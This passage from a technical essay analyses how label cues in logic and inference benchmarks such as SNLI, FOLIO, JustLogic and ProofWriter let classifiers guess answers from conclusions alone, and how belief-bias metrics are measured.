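| Trained on conclusions from | SNLI | Llama 2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
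| SNLI | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

BERT, when trained and tested on the same source, scored 86% to 96% on the model-written conclusions and 72% on the human-written ones. A much simpler word-count classifier scored 80% to 92% on the model-written sets and 64% on SNLI.

Surprisingly, a classifier trained on human-written conclusions did better on GPT-4's conclusions (88% in the table) than on human-written ones. GPT-4 apparently follows many of the same routines as the crowd workers, but more consistently.

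Proebsting and Poliak also note that classifiers trained on one model's conclusions do better on the other models' conclusions than on SNLI, and suggest that the models might share biases. It seems more likely that at least part of this difference arises because SNLI is harder to classify, whatever the training data. Classifiers trained on one model's conclusions average 73.5% on the sets written by the other two models, while the classifier trained on human conclusions averages 74% on the three model-written sets. If the models shared many habits that people lack, the first average should be clearly higher than the second.

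There are three labels per caption, so GPT-4 wrote about 44,500 contradictions for the training set. More than 10,000 of them, over a fifth, contain the phrase "swimming in a pool". "Sitting on a bench" occurs more than 10,000 times in Mistral's set. In the same number of SNLI items, the most frequent give-away for contradiction is "sleeping", found in under 4% of the contradictions.

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, an extended version of the study, measured how few words a classifier needs. With only the ten most informative words, it scored above 60% on every model-written set but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI. The model-written sets share a few widespread wording habits, whereas SNLI's cue comes from many small ones. Removing ten words from SNLI would therefore hardly weaken its cue, but doing the same to GPT-4's version might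 weaken it considerably, at least until the model began to overuse other words.

Some of the repeated words come from the prompt. The example of an entailment in the instructions begins with "There", and 99% of the conclusions containing that word in Mistral's set are entailments. "Catch" is a give-away for the neutral label in Llama 2's set, and "sitting" and "couch" are give-aways for contradiction in Mistral's. All of these words appear in the example about the two dogs, which seems to have influenced the crowd workers too.

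The procedure probably added to the repetition. SNLI had a large pool of workers with different habits, and its instructions advised them not to reuse the same sentence. The language models could not follow that advice because they handled each caption separately, with no record of what they had already written. If swimming is the most obvious way to contradict one hiking caption, it will be for the next one too. The study also used a single prompt and models from 2023. Other prompts or newer models might produce more variety, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that the usual SNLI instructions did not prevent the problem.

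The researchers checked 300 pairs from each source by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, 89.7% of Llama 2's and 83.7% of Mistral's. BERT, which did not see the premises, correctly predicted 96%, 91% and 86% of the labels. Allowing for some sampling error, it matched the labels at least as often as two people who read both sentences. On SNLI, people agreed with 92.7% of the labels, while BERT correctly predicted only 72%.

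This can happen because the label records what the model was asked to write, which is not always what it wrote. The researchers rejected 27% of the entailments they checked from Llama 2, but a failed entailment can still be worded like an entailment. The classifier detects which kind of sentence the model was asked for, even when the model failed to produce it.

### Logic datasets with a writer who knows the label

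These results come from photo captions and exam questions. How far they apply to a logic dataset depends on what its writer had to decide. Routines develop when a writer is told to "write something that does not follow" and has to invent the content of the conclusion. A writer who is given a finished logical formula only has to turn it into a sentence, and the same language model can do either job.

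In *LogicBench* (2024), GPT-3.5 wrote everyday sentences, a separate program produced their negations, and templates combined the sentences into premises and questions according to an inference rule. For modus tollens (if p then q; not q; therefore not p), one question is whether Liam didn't finish his work early, and the answer is yes. Reversing the statement gives a second question with the answer no. GPT-3.5 wrote the underlying sentence before either answer existed, so it wasn't writing to a label. It later reworked the premises into a short narrative, but both questions share that narrative. Any conclusion-only cue in this yes/no version would have to come from the fixed templates, such as where they put the negation.

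In the multiple-choice version, by contrast, the correct option is the statement that the inference rule yields, while the three incorrect options come from prompting a language model for statements that don't follow. GPT-4 wrote neutrals and contradictions for SNLI in a similar way. The multiple-choice version may be worse in one respect, because its correct and incorrect options come from different processes, and a classifier could learn to identify the incorrect ones by their style alone.

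For the stories based on Wikipedia topics, FOLIO's writers also wrote both the premises and the conclusions and labeled each conclusion. They could easily have developed habits for writing conclusions that were meant to be false or unknown. They were trained in logic and fewer in number than SNLI's workers, but the ReClor results suggest that expertise only partly prevents such habits.

For the template-based stories, the writers' task was closer to putting a given logical form into words, since the template supplied both the form and the label of each conclusion. In one template from the FOLIO paper by Han and colleagues, the short conclusion "a is an S" is labeled unknown, and a long conditional about the categories A, B, C and D is labeled true. If long conditionals were usually true across the templates, a classifier could learn this from the conclusions alone. Han and colleagues put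 different stories in the training and test sets, but stories based on the same template could still appear in both.

One of their results is compatible with such a cue. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model did slightly better on the template stories than on the Wikipedia ones (63.5% against 60.7%), while GPT-4, given only a few examples in its prompt, did far worse on the template stories (53.1% against 75.4%). The researchers explain that fine-tuning can teach a model some of the templates' logical patterns. Those patterns might involve the premises, the conclusions or both, and only a test without premises could show which.

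Unlike SNLI, FOLIO also has guidelines that standardize certain phrases, such as "either-or" for an exclusive choice, which leaves writers less room for their own habits. Such rules make the wording follow the formula more closely, but they don't prevent artifacts if the formulas themselves differ between labels.

### Language models that only verbalize

ProverQA relies on verbalization throughout. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, describe three steps:

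1. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, writes a background story about a named character, based on a random keyword. In the paper's example, the character is Sawyer and the keyword is "elegant".
2. A program builds the logic of the problem backwards from the conclusion. It gives the conclusion a truth value and samples a formula that links it to new facts, such as (f₁ ∧ f₂) → f₃, where f₃ is the conclusion. The prover Prover9 works out the truth values of f₁ and f₂, and the program repeats the process for each of them.
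3. Llama replaces the symbols with descriptions that suit the story, such as "poet" or "musician", and turns the formulas into sentences.

As in SNLI, the label here is set before the sentence is written. But Llama can't make a conclusion false by writing that Sawyer goes to a swimming pool, because the formula already determines what the sentence must mean.

Information theory makes the advantage precise. Let F be the conclusion's formula, W its wording and L the label. If the verbalizer receives F and nothing else that depends on the label, then

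I(W; L) ≤ I(F; L)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The wording can't reveal more about the label than the formula does. If the formulas are balanced, so that each form of conclusion occurs equally often with each label, the sentences can't give the label away either. If negated formulas are mostly false, however, the sentences will inherit that cue. Verbalization can even make a cue easier to exploit, since a pretrained classifier may handle the word "not" better than an unfamiliar symbol.

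The guarantee fails if the verbalizer's prompt includes the conclusion's truth value, because the model could then word true and false conclusions differently. Qi and colleagues give Llama the sentences it has already translated, to keep the wording consistent. The guarantee can also fail if these include the premises, because a capable model could in principle work out whether the conclusion follows, and its choice of words might reflect the answer. This is probably a much weaker influence than an explicit instruction to write a contradiction. A designer could remove this influence by having the model verbalize each conclusion without the premises, using a fixed list of names and descriptions for consistency.

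When Llama verbalizes a rule, it writes a general version ("Everyone is either a musician or a poet, but not both") and a version about the character alone. It keeps the general version only if it agrees with common sense, so the wording depends on what is plausible in the real world. ProverQA allows conclusions that are themselves rules, and for these the wording could help a conclusion-only classifier if plausibility were also related to the label.

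### The missing measurements

No one appears to have published a score for a classifier trained on FOLIO's conclusions alone. Han and colleagues fine-tuned several models with the premises included, and these scored between 56.8% and 65.9% on the test set, against a majority baseline of 38.5%. Without a conclusion-only score, it is unclear how much of the improvement over the baseline required the premises. The researchers also shuffled the premises and found that accuracy usually changed by only about one point. This rules out premise order as an important cue but does not test for cues in the conclusions. The existing results without premises for FOLIO and the exam-based dataset LogiQA come from prompting, which can miss wording habits.

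The three-step procedures used to build LogicBench and ProverQA don't include a conclusion-only test, so the size of any cue in either dataset is best treated as unknown. High conclusion-only scores on SNLI don't show how large the cues are in any of the three datasets, because their writers had different tasks from SNLI's writers.

FOLIO and ProverQA would allow a more informative test than SNLI does, because they supply a formula for every sentence. A researcher could train one classifier on the conclusions' sentences and another on their formulas, with neutral symbols replacing the nouns and descriptions. If the formulas alone predicted the label, the cue would be in the logical form, and better wording would not remove it. If the label could be predicted only from the sentences, the cue would come from their word choice or subject matter. Testing FOLIO's Wikipedia stories and template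 stories separately would also show whether people leave stronger cues when they invent conclusions than when they fill in a template, although FOLIO has only about 1,400 conclusions, so the test could detect only a fairly large difference.

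## Conclusions whose real-world truth predicts the label

Even if writers chose their words without regard to the label, a reader could guess many labels by knowing which conclusions are true. Someone who writes a realistic argument about the Olympics or wild turkeys usually starts from facts, as FOLIO's writers did when they took topics from Wikipedia pages. Whatever follows from true premises is also true, so the entailed conclusions are true and the contradicted ones false, while neutral ones can be either. Breaking this pattern requires a false premise, and few people write one unprompted when they want a text to sound realistic.

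How much this gives away depends on how many conclusions the reader can check. Suppose that the three labels are equally frequent, all the premises are true, and half of the neutral conclusions are true. Two thirds of the true conclusions are then entailed and two thirds of the false ones are contradicted, so a reader who knows every fact gets 67% right without the premises. But nobody can look up whether Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey. If the reader knows the facts behind a share k of the conclusions and guesses the rest, the expected accuracy is

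k · 2/3 + (1 − k) · 1/3 = 1/3 + k/3

### Language models without the premises

Language models encode many facts, so the no-premise prompt test is a natural way to look for this cue. Chen and colleagues ran it on five datasets, first with GPT-4 and then with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. They later repeated it without the instruction that the answers should be about equally frequent. The last two columns give the absolute distance from chance in that repeat, in percentage points.

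| Dataset | Chance (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Llama 3 (%) | GPT-4 distance, new prompt | Llama 3 distance, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | 25.0 | 52.1 | 48.3 | 25.4 | 25.0 |
| FOLIO | 33.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 9.6 | 8.1 |
| ProofWriter | 33.3 | 37.0 | 24.7 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| CLUTRR | 6.3 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 0.7 | 9.7 |
| JustLogic | 33.3 | 33.7 | 39.0 | 2.7 | 4.4 |

The two datasets written by people have the largest distances under the original prompt. One FOLIO question is whether the United States won the most medals at the last summer Olympics, which a model can answer from memory. General knowledge does not help with a typical ProofWriter conclusion, such as "Gary is not red".

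By the formula above, GPT-4's score of 40.0% on FOLIO corresponds to k = 20%, and Llama's 43.3% to k = 30%. But truth may not explain the whole gap above chance, and GPT-4's gap may not even be real. Chen and colleagues don't report how many items they used for this test, and on a sample the size of FOLIO's validation set, 40% would be at the edge of the range expected from guessing. Llama's score and the repeat with the new prompt make a real cue more likely, though all the runs used the same items and so share some sampling error. FOLIO probably has a small truth cue that models can use.

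The JustLogic paper also doesn't report the class balance of the other four datasets. Always giving the most frequent label would score 38.5% on FOLIO's test set, not 33.3%.

The label "uncertain" is a further complication because it is also the reasonable answer for a model that hasn't seen the premises. A model that always gave this answer would have an accuracy equal to the share of items with that label. Llama might therefore have scored 24.7% on ProofWriter only because it often answered "uncertain" on a sample with few such items. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may be biased against statements whose truth value matches reality. That explanation seems less likely for ProofWriter, because its statements, such as those about Gary's color or whether a bald eagle is rough, have little connection to real-world facts.

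Class balance cannot explain a gap as large as the one on LogiQA 2.0, and neither can chance unless the sample was tiny. The questions come from the Chinese civil service exam, and the model still sees each question's four answer options when the passage is missing. General knowledge may be enough to tell whether some of the options are true. But the right option may also be worded more cautiously than the others, as the results on ReClor suggest, and GPT-4 may have seen some of the published questions in training. Real-world truth therefore accounts for at most the full 27 points, and possibly far fewer.

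In CLUTRR, a program-generated dataset about family relationships, knowledge can help even when a question has no real-world answer. The model chooses among 16 possible relations between two named people, such as brother or granddaughter. First names usually reveal a person's sex, which would rule out about half of the relations and raise chance accuracy from 6.3% to 12.5%. Llama's accuracy was close to the higher figure, at 11.7%.

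In JustLogic, real-world truth seems to predict the labels better than GPT-4's 33.7% accuracy suggests. Chen and colleagues describe the truth values of its conclusions as randomly determined, but true and false aren't equally likely. The program builds conclusions from sentences that the researchers treat as factually true, and negates the proved conclusion only 30% of the time. "False" items use the negation of the proved conclusion, so the label should match real-world truth for roughly 70% of both "true" and "false" items. A reader who knew every fact and answered "true" or "false" accordingly would get about 46% of all items right.

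GPT-4 may have missed this because random general statements, such as "every soul is a candidate for immortality", are often hard to judge true or false. It may also have answered "uncertain" for many of them. A near-chance score from one model does not show that truth and label are unrelated.

### Rewriting FOLIO against common sense

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to break the link between a conclusion's real-world truth and its label. They took 81 FOLIO items and rewrote the premises by hand to violate common sense. A rewrite that keeps the logical form also keeps the label, but an entailed conclusion may now be false in the real world. A model that relies only on the premises should do equally well on the original and rewritten items.

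The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM-2 and an early Claude model. Logic was one of eleven tasks they altered this way. Others included arithmetic in base 9 and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. The models usually stayed above chance on the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. To check that a model had understood the change, they also showed it an original premise and the rewritten one and asked which was true under the new assumptions.

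This is evidence that the models of 2023 reasoned better when the premises agreed with real-world knowledge. It is weaker evidence that they guessed the label from the conclusion, because strange premises might be harder to follow for other reasons. The sample is also small. With 81 items, an accuracy of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±10 points.

### Crossing validity with believability

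Later researchers used a crossed design from the start, writing both valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions, so that a conclusion's truth does not help predict the label. If believability still influences a model's answers, this content effect comes from the model rather than the dataset. Psychologists call the same tendency in people belief bias, and have known since the 1980s that people often accept an invalid syllogism because its conclusion is plausible.

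SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, used this design for its 2026 Task 11, the competition behind the 960 training arguments mentioned earlier. Its four subtasks covered syllogisms in English, in English with irrelevant premises added, and in both of these forms across several languages. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, give the sizes of the four groups in the training data:

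| | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | 240 | 240 |
| **Invalid** | 234 | 246 |

Judging by believability alone would get 486 of the 960 right, or 50.6%, against a majority baseline of 50.0%.

The competition ranked systems by accuracy and content effect together. Let VB, VU, IB and IU be a system's accuracy, in percent, on valid-believable, valid-unbelievable, invalid-believable and invalid-unbelievable arguments. The content effect, CE, averages four differences:

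CE = ¼ (|VB − VU| + |IB − IU| + |VB − IB| + |VU − IU|)

The combined score is

accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

so only a system with no mistakes can reach 100.

The first two differences compare believable with unbelievable conclusions. The last two compare valid with invalid arguments, and they can be large even for a system that ignores content. Akinfaderin and Diallo tested such a system, in which a language model extracted each syllogism's logical form and a prover decided whether it was valid. Extraction errors often made a valid argument invalid but seldom made an invalid one valid, so the system scored 50.5% and 53.9% on the two valid groups, and 98.0% and 97.2% on the two invalid ones. Believability made little difference, yet the content effect was 26.28, mostly because the system leaned towards answering "invalid".

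Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, found a second problem. Because CE adds up absolute differences, random errors can only increase it. For a system with the same true accuracy *a* in every group and N items per group, they derive an expected content effect of about

200 · √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

The English test set has 191 items, or about 48 per group, so an unbiased system with 98% accuracy would average a content effect of about 2.3 by chance. That alone lowers its combined score to about 45. Kartáč and colleagues compared the submissions on this test set with simulated unbiased systems and found that only four had a significantly larger content effect than the simulations.

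The score is most sensitive when a system is nearly perfect. One mistake among roughly 190 items lowers it from 100 to 58, as in the results of Shaikh and colleagues for the multilingual subtask (99.48% accuracy, content effect 1.04, score 58.05). A ranking by this score is therefore weak evidence of which of two good systems is less influenced by content.

Some of the labels are also wrong or debatable. Kartáč and colleagues examined 21 disagreements between their system and the labels in 500 training items. They attributed ten to logically incorrect labels and nine to differences between Aristotle's logic, which the organizers followed, and the modern logic of the prover. Such errors matter little when comparing believable and unbelievable arguments if they are equally common in both groups, but they can easily determine how systems rank.

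### How large the effect is in language models

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, use a measure that avoids the first problem. With accuracies as fractions, their content effect is

½ [(VB − VU) + (IU − IB)]

A system that always answers "invalid" scores zero, because its bias toward that answer cancels out within each bracket. The differences also keep their signs, so random errors can raise or lower the result but don't inflate it on average.

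Their dataset covers all 64 pairs of syllogistic premises, each filled in with ten sets of related terms such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines". Half of the 1,280 syllogisms have a plausible conclusion and half an implausible one. The table shows test accuracy in percent for two of the models when they answered directly and when they reasoned step by step.

| Group | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, step by step |
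|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

When Qwen2.5 answered directly, it accepted about a third of the invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, compared with 2% of those with implausible ones. It also rejected 39% of the valid arguments whose conclusions were implausible. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the effect in both models.

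Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. They recorded a model's internal activations just before it answered, and subtracted the average for arguments it judged invalid from the average for those it judged valid. The difference is a direction in activation space that represents validity. They computed a direction for plausibility in the same way, from the model's judgments of single statements as true or false. The two directions were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64 in the two models above, where 1 means identical directions. The directions for two unrelated yes/no distinctions, used as controls, had cosine similarities of only −0.17 to 0.13 with the validity direction.

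The similarity between the plausibility and validity directions seems to affect the models' behavior. Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction in some of the later layers flipped many of the models' validity judgments, and models with more similar directions tended to have larger content effects. Adding a vector meant to separate the two tasks reduced Qwen2.5's content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 and slightly increased its accuracy. But the similarity can't be the full explanation, because step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the content effect without making the two directions significantly less similar.

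Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that models confuse truth with validity because most valid arguments in the training text also have true premises. If so, truth predicts validity in pretraining text for the same reason as in FOLIO. They present no evidence for this, but it is plausible, since people mostly write down arguments for things they believe.

### A belief-bias figure that mostly measures something else

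Newer and larger models seem to do better, but some of the figures are hard to interpret. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They define belief bias as accuracy where validity and believability agree minus accuracy where they conflict. Four models (GLM-4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B) had a bias of less than 2 points in either direction. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest bias, at 46.9 points.

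The four low values are convincing, since these models answered at least 99% of the items correctly and had little room for bias. The high values are less convincing because the dataset isn't balanced. Half the syllogisms are nonsense versions with invented words like "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues count all of these as unbelievable. Their totals imply 18 valid-believable, 58 valid-unbelievable, 20 invalid-believable and 64 invalid-unbelievable items. A program that ignored the argument and always answered "invalid" would be right on 64 of the 82 items where validity and believability agree, and on 20 of the 78 where they conflict, which gives it a belief bias of 52 points.

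The paper's precision and recall figures allow an estimate of how much of each model's bias comes from such a correlation between believability and validity. The middle column below shows the bias a model would have if it accepted valid and invalid arguments at its usual rate for each, regardless of whether the conclusion was believable.

| Model | Reported bias | Expected from the lean alone | Remainder |
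|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +46.9 | +42.9 | +4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +31.6 | +23.1 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | +28.0 | +29.8 | −1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −13.7 | −24.6 | +10.9 |

Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, and this low acceptance rate accounts for nearly all of its 46.9 points of reported bias. Gemma has the lowest reported bias of the 14 models, but this is partly because it accepts most arguments. After removing the effect of acceptance rate, Gemma has the largest remaining bias of the four models. These remainders are rough, and the nonsense items dilute them, since invented words can't be believable or unbelievable. They suggest that belief bias in these models is much smaller than the reported figures, and that ranking models by reported bias is unreliable.

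### When relying on knowledge is reasonable

It can be sensible to consider whether a conclusion is true when judging whether the argument is valid. If someone trusts the premises and knows that the conclusion is false, the argument must be invalid. Even when the premises are only likely to be true, a false conclusion is good evidence that the argument is invalid. Suppose that half of all arguments are valid, and that the conclusion is true for 90% of the valid ones and 50% of the invalid ones. An argument then has a 64% chance of being valid if its conclusion is true and a 17% chance if it is false. Labeling arguments valid when their conclusions are true and invalid otherwise would be right 70% of the time.

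A scorer that ignores truth therefore discards useful evidence on realistic arguments. If its only purpose were to sort such arguments as accurately as possible, this would be a real drawback, and a crossed test set would understate how well a scorer with real-world knowledge does in practice.

People most need a scorer that judges validity alone when they don't know whether the conclusion is true, or disagree about it, so they should not have to rely on the scorer's estimate of its truth. A scorer that uses the conclusion's truth to judge validity will pass bad arguments for accepted claims and reject good arguments for surprising ones. It will also fail on proofs by contradiction, which validly derive false statements from a false assumption until they reach an impossibility.

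Letting real-world plausibility affect a validity score also risks counting the same evidence twice. Someone judging whether an argument is sound might multiply its validity score by an estimate of how likely the premises are to be true. That estimate already accounts for plausibility, so the validity score should measure only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Keeping the two judgments separate loses nothing, because a user who knows that the premises are true and the conclusion false can still reject the argument on that ground.

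## Programs that build the conclusion differently for each label

A program that generates arguments needs one procedure for conclusions that follow from the premises and another for conclusions that don't, and the two can produce different patterns in the text. This can happen even though the program has no writing habits and can use sentences regardless of whether they are true. JustLogic is the best-documented case, because Chen and colleagues published its generator and measured the scores of several rules that involve no reasoning.

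### One argument, three conclusions

In one of the paper's examples, the program builds a two-step proof of a statement c. It picks disjunctive syllogism for the last step (b or c; not b; therefore c) and modus ponens to prove "not b" (if a then not b; a; therefore not b). This leaves three premises: "b or c", "if a then not b", and "a".

To put this into words, the program has 16 stock phrases for plain statements, 15 for negations, 11 for conditionals and 8 for disjunctions. In the example, c is "Japan is in Asia". If a is "relics are artifacts" and b is "dogs are capable of barking", the premises might read:

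- It is a fact that either dogs are capable of barking or Japan is in Asia.
- Once we know that relics are artifacts, we also know that it is not true that dogs are capable of barking.
- The claim that relics are artifacts holds true.

The program then produces the conclusion that a model has to judge, using a different procedure for each label. The sentence about volcanoes in the table is an example of what the program might draw.

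| Label | Procedure | Possible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| True | Put the derived statement in a stock phrase | The claim that Japan is in Asia holds true. |
| False | Put the negation of the derived statement in a stock phrase | The claim that Japan is in Asia does not reflect reality. |
| Uncertain | Draw another sentence on the same topic from outside the argument | Japan has many volcanoes. |

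The third label is correct, since the premises could be true whether or not Japan had any volcanoes. But an uncertain conclusion doesn't have to introduce material that isn't in the premises. Chen and colleagues checked with truth tables that every "true" item needs all of its premises. Deleting the premise about relics would therefore make "The claim that Japan is in Asia holds true" uncertain too, even though it would keep its stock phrase and its words would still appear in the first premise.

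### Three traces of the procedure

Sentences from outside the argument often appear exactly as they stand in the collection. Chen and colleagues found a stock phrase in 94.2% of "true" conclusions, 99.1% of "false" ones and only 37.9% of "uncertain" ones. (They describe the phrases as always present in the first two groups, but one of their own illustrations of a "true" item has a bare sentence as its conclusion.)

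The test set has 344 true, 339 false and 367 uncertain items. By these percentages, about 251 conclusions have no stock phrase, and 228 of them (91%) are uncertain. A rule that labels conclusions without a stock phrase "uncertain" and all others "true or false" is right for about 888 of the 1,050 items, or 84.6%. Chen and colleagues report the same figure for this two-way distinction.

The program negates only 30% of the statements it sets out to prove, so about 30% of "true" conclusions and 70% of "false" ones are negated. Guessing "false" whenever the stock phrase is a negation is therefore right about 70% of the time.

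Word overlap between the premises and the conclusion also differs by label. A true or false conclusion repeats a statement from the argument, or its negation, so most of its words are already in the premises. The longest run of words that a conclusion shares with its premises averages 10.4 words for "true" items, 10.3 for "false" and 2.5 for "uncertain". The premises contain 85% of the conclusion's content words for "true" items, 83% for "false" and 29% for "uncertain".

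The overlap cue is partly sound logic. If the premises are consistent and share nothing with the conclusion, they can't prove or disprove it, unless the conclusion is true or false by logic alone. The opposite inference, that premises that mention a conclusion must prove or disprove it, is invalid in general. It works on JustLogic because the program hardly ever produces an uncertain conclusion that the premises mention.

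### Scores without any reasoning

Chen and colleagues combined these cues into simple rules and also trained word-count classifiers. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Baseline | Reads the premises | Overall | True | False | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "uncertain" | no | 35.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Word classifier, conclusion only | no | 63.2 | 57.3 | 65.8 | 66.5 |
| Stock-phrase rule | no | 66.4 | 66.0 | 71.4 | 62.1 |
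| Word classifier, premises and conclusion | yes | 38.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 | 42.5 |
| Overlap rule, text only | yes | 71.8 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 85.3 |
| Overlap rule, with the program's record of which letter is which sentence | yes | 79.6 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 94.6 |

The stock-phrase rule predicts "uncertain" when the conclusion is a bare sentence, "false" when it has a negating phrase, and "true" when it has any other phrase. The overlap rules predict "uncertain" when the premises don't contain the conclusion's statement. Otherwise, they predict "false" if the conclusion is negated and "true" if it is not. The overlap rule that uses the program's record beats seven of the ten language models that Chen and colleagues tested.

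They attribute these scores to stock phrases and overlap, but the uneven use of negation also contributes a good deal. If the program negated half of the statements it proved, negation would not help predict the label. The stock-phrase rule's score would fall to about 53%, and the better overlap rule's to about 66%.

When the word classifier also read the premises, its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 38.4%, close to the majority baseline. The premises contain the same stock phrases, so word counts over the whole text probably no longer show whether the conclusion contains one. A simple classifier can therefore score poorly on the full text even when the conclusions contain cues.

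The 63.2% is also far above the 33.7% that GPT-4 scored when prompted without premises, partly because a model can learn the stock-phrase cue only from labeled examples. World knowledge also leads to wrong answers on bare conclusions. A well-informed model would likely answer "true" to "Japan has many volcanoes", but about 91% of bare conclusions are labeled "uncertain".

### Do prompted models use the cues?

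Chen and colleagues re-scored their models on the items that the better overlap rule gets wrong. GPT-5.5 dropped by 5.6 points and Llama3-70B by 15.5, which widened the gap between them from 24.2 to 34.1 points. They conclude that the cues substantially inflate the scores of weaker models but inflate GPT-5.5's score very little.

Much of the drop comes from the subset's mix of labels. Judging by its accuracy on each label, the rule gets about 97 true, 97 false and 20 uncertain items wrong. Uncertain items, on which every model does best, therefore make up 9% of this subset, compared with 35% of the full test set. A model's accuracy would fall on the subset even if, within each label, it did as well on these items as on the others. The fourth column below shows the accuracy to expect in that case.

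| Model | All items | Rule is wrong | Expected from the mix of labels | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8 | 83.2 | 86.0 | −2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.8 | 77.4 | −3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 55.1 | 54.8 | +0.3 |
| Llama3-70B | 64.6 | 49.1 | 52.1 | −3.0 |

The subset has 214 items, so sampling error is between 5 and 7 points and none of these remainders is clearly different from zero. GPT-5.5 and Llama3-70B have almost the same remainder. DeepSeek R1 may be an exception. It scored 66.2%, compared with about 76% expected from the mix of labels, but it answered only about 70 of these items.

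Llama3-70B's large drop seems to come mainly from answering "uncertain" too often. It gave this answer for 56.3% of all items, including about a third of those labeled true or false. A model that followed the overlap rule would almost never answer "uncertain" on true or false items, because the premises contain the statements in their conclusions. It is more likely that Llama answers "uncertain" when it fails to find a proof.

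Human participants scored 77.8% on questions where the rule gives the wrong answer and 73.0% overall. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that people weren't using the rule. That is plausible, but the 77.8% is probably based on only about 25 answers.

The premise-swapping control described earlier can't show whether a model uses overlap, because after the swap a model that only looked for the conclusion in the premises would answer "uncertain", just like one that reasons correctly. In a separate control, shuffling the premises within an item raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy and lowered Llama3-8B's, by about three points at most.

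### RuleTaker and ProofWriter

JustLogic draws its uncertain conclusions from outside the argument, but a program can also build them from the argument's own vocabulary. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson did this for RuleTaker, the dataset on which ProofWriter builds, in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020). Their program generates up to 16 facts ("Bob is big") and up to nine rules ("Big people are rough"), derives everything that follows, and chooses four kinds of conclusion in equal numbers: facts it has proved, negations of facts it has proved, facts it couldn't prove, and negations of facts it couldn't prove.

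RuleTaker uses the closed-world assumption, so whatever the program can't prove counts as false. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, kept a closed-world version and added an open-world one, in which unproved statements are "unknown". The change affects half of the conclusions:

| Conclusion | Example | Closed-world label | Open-world label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved fact | Bob is rough. | true | true |
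| Negation of a proved fact | Bob is not rough. | false | false |
| Unproved fact | Bob is kind. | false | unknown |
| Negation of an unproved fact | Bob is not kind. | true | unknown |

In the closed-world column, each label has one plain and one negated kind of conclusion, so the word "not" doesn't help predict the label. Clark and colleagues negated some of the unproved facts for diversity, which also balanced negation across the labels. But in theories whose rules can prove negative facts, negated conclusions are true somewhat more often than false, because a proved fact may itself contain "not".

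In the open-world column, the true conclusion is plain and the false one is negated. If the three labels are equally frequent, guessing "true" for plain conclusions and "false" for negated ones is right two thirds of the time, against a baseline of one third. Without the unknown items, it would always be right. The cue in the actual dataset is weaker because the program can also prove negative facts in the open-world version. Tafjord and colleagues describe this version as similar to the original apart from the kind of reasoning, so its conclusions were probably chosen in much the same way. That would explain the negation cue that Juran and colleagues found in ProofWriter. Relabeling alone can create such a cue, so a dataset needs a new conclusion-only test whenever its labels change.

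Overlap seems to be less useful on RuleTaker than on JustLogic. Clark and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa only on questions that it could answer by finding the statement among the given facts. It answered all such test questions correctly, but apparently learned to label anything not stated in the facts as false. It scored 53.5% on a test set with proofs of up to five steps, where guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy on questions that need four steps was 10.2%, because most of those concern facts that are provable but not stated.

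To check that the datasets weren't trivially solvable, Clark and colleagues also trained a simpler NLI model, which relates the words of the premises to those of the conclusion. It scored between 57.8% and 72.5%, so something much simpler than chaining rules does help. But because this model read the premises, its scores don't show how much the conclusion alone contributed. A simple model can miss a cue when it sees the whole item and still find it when the premises are withheld, as JustLogic's word classifier did.

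### LogicNLI and its fourth label

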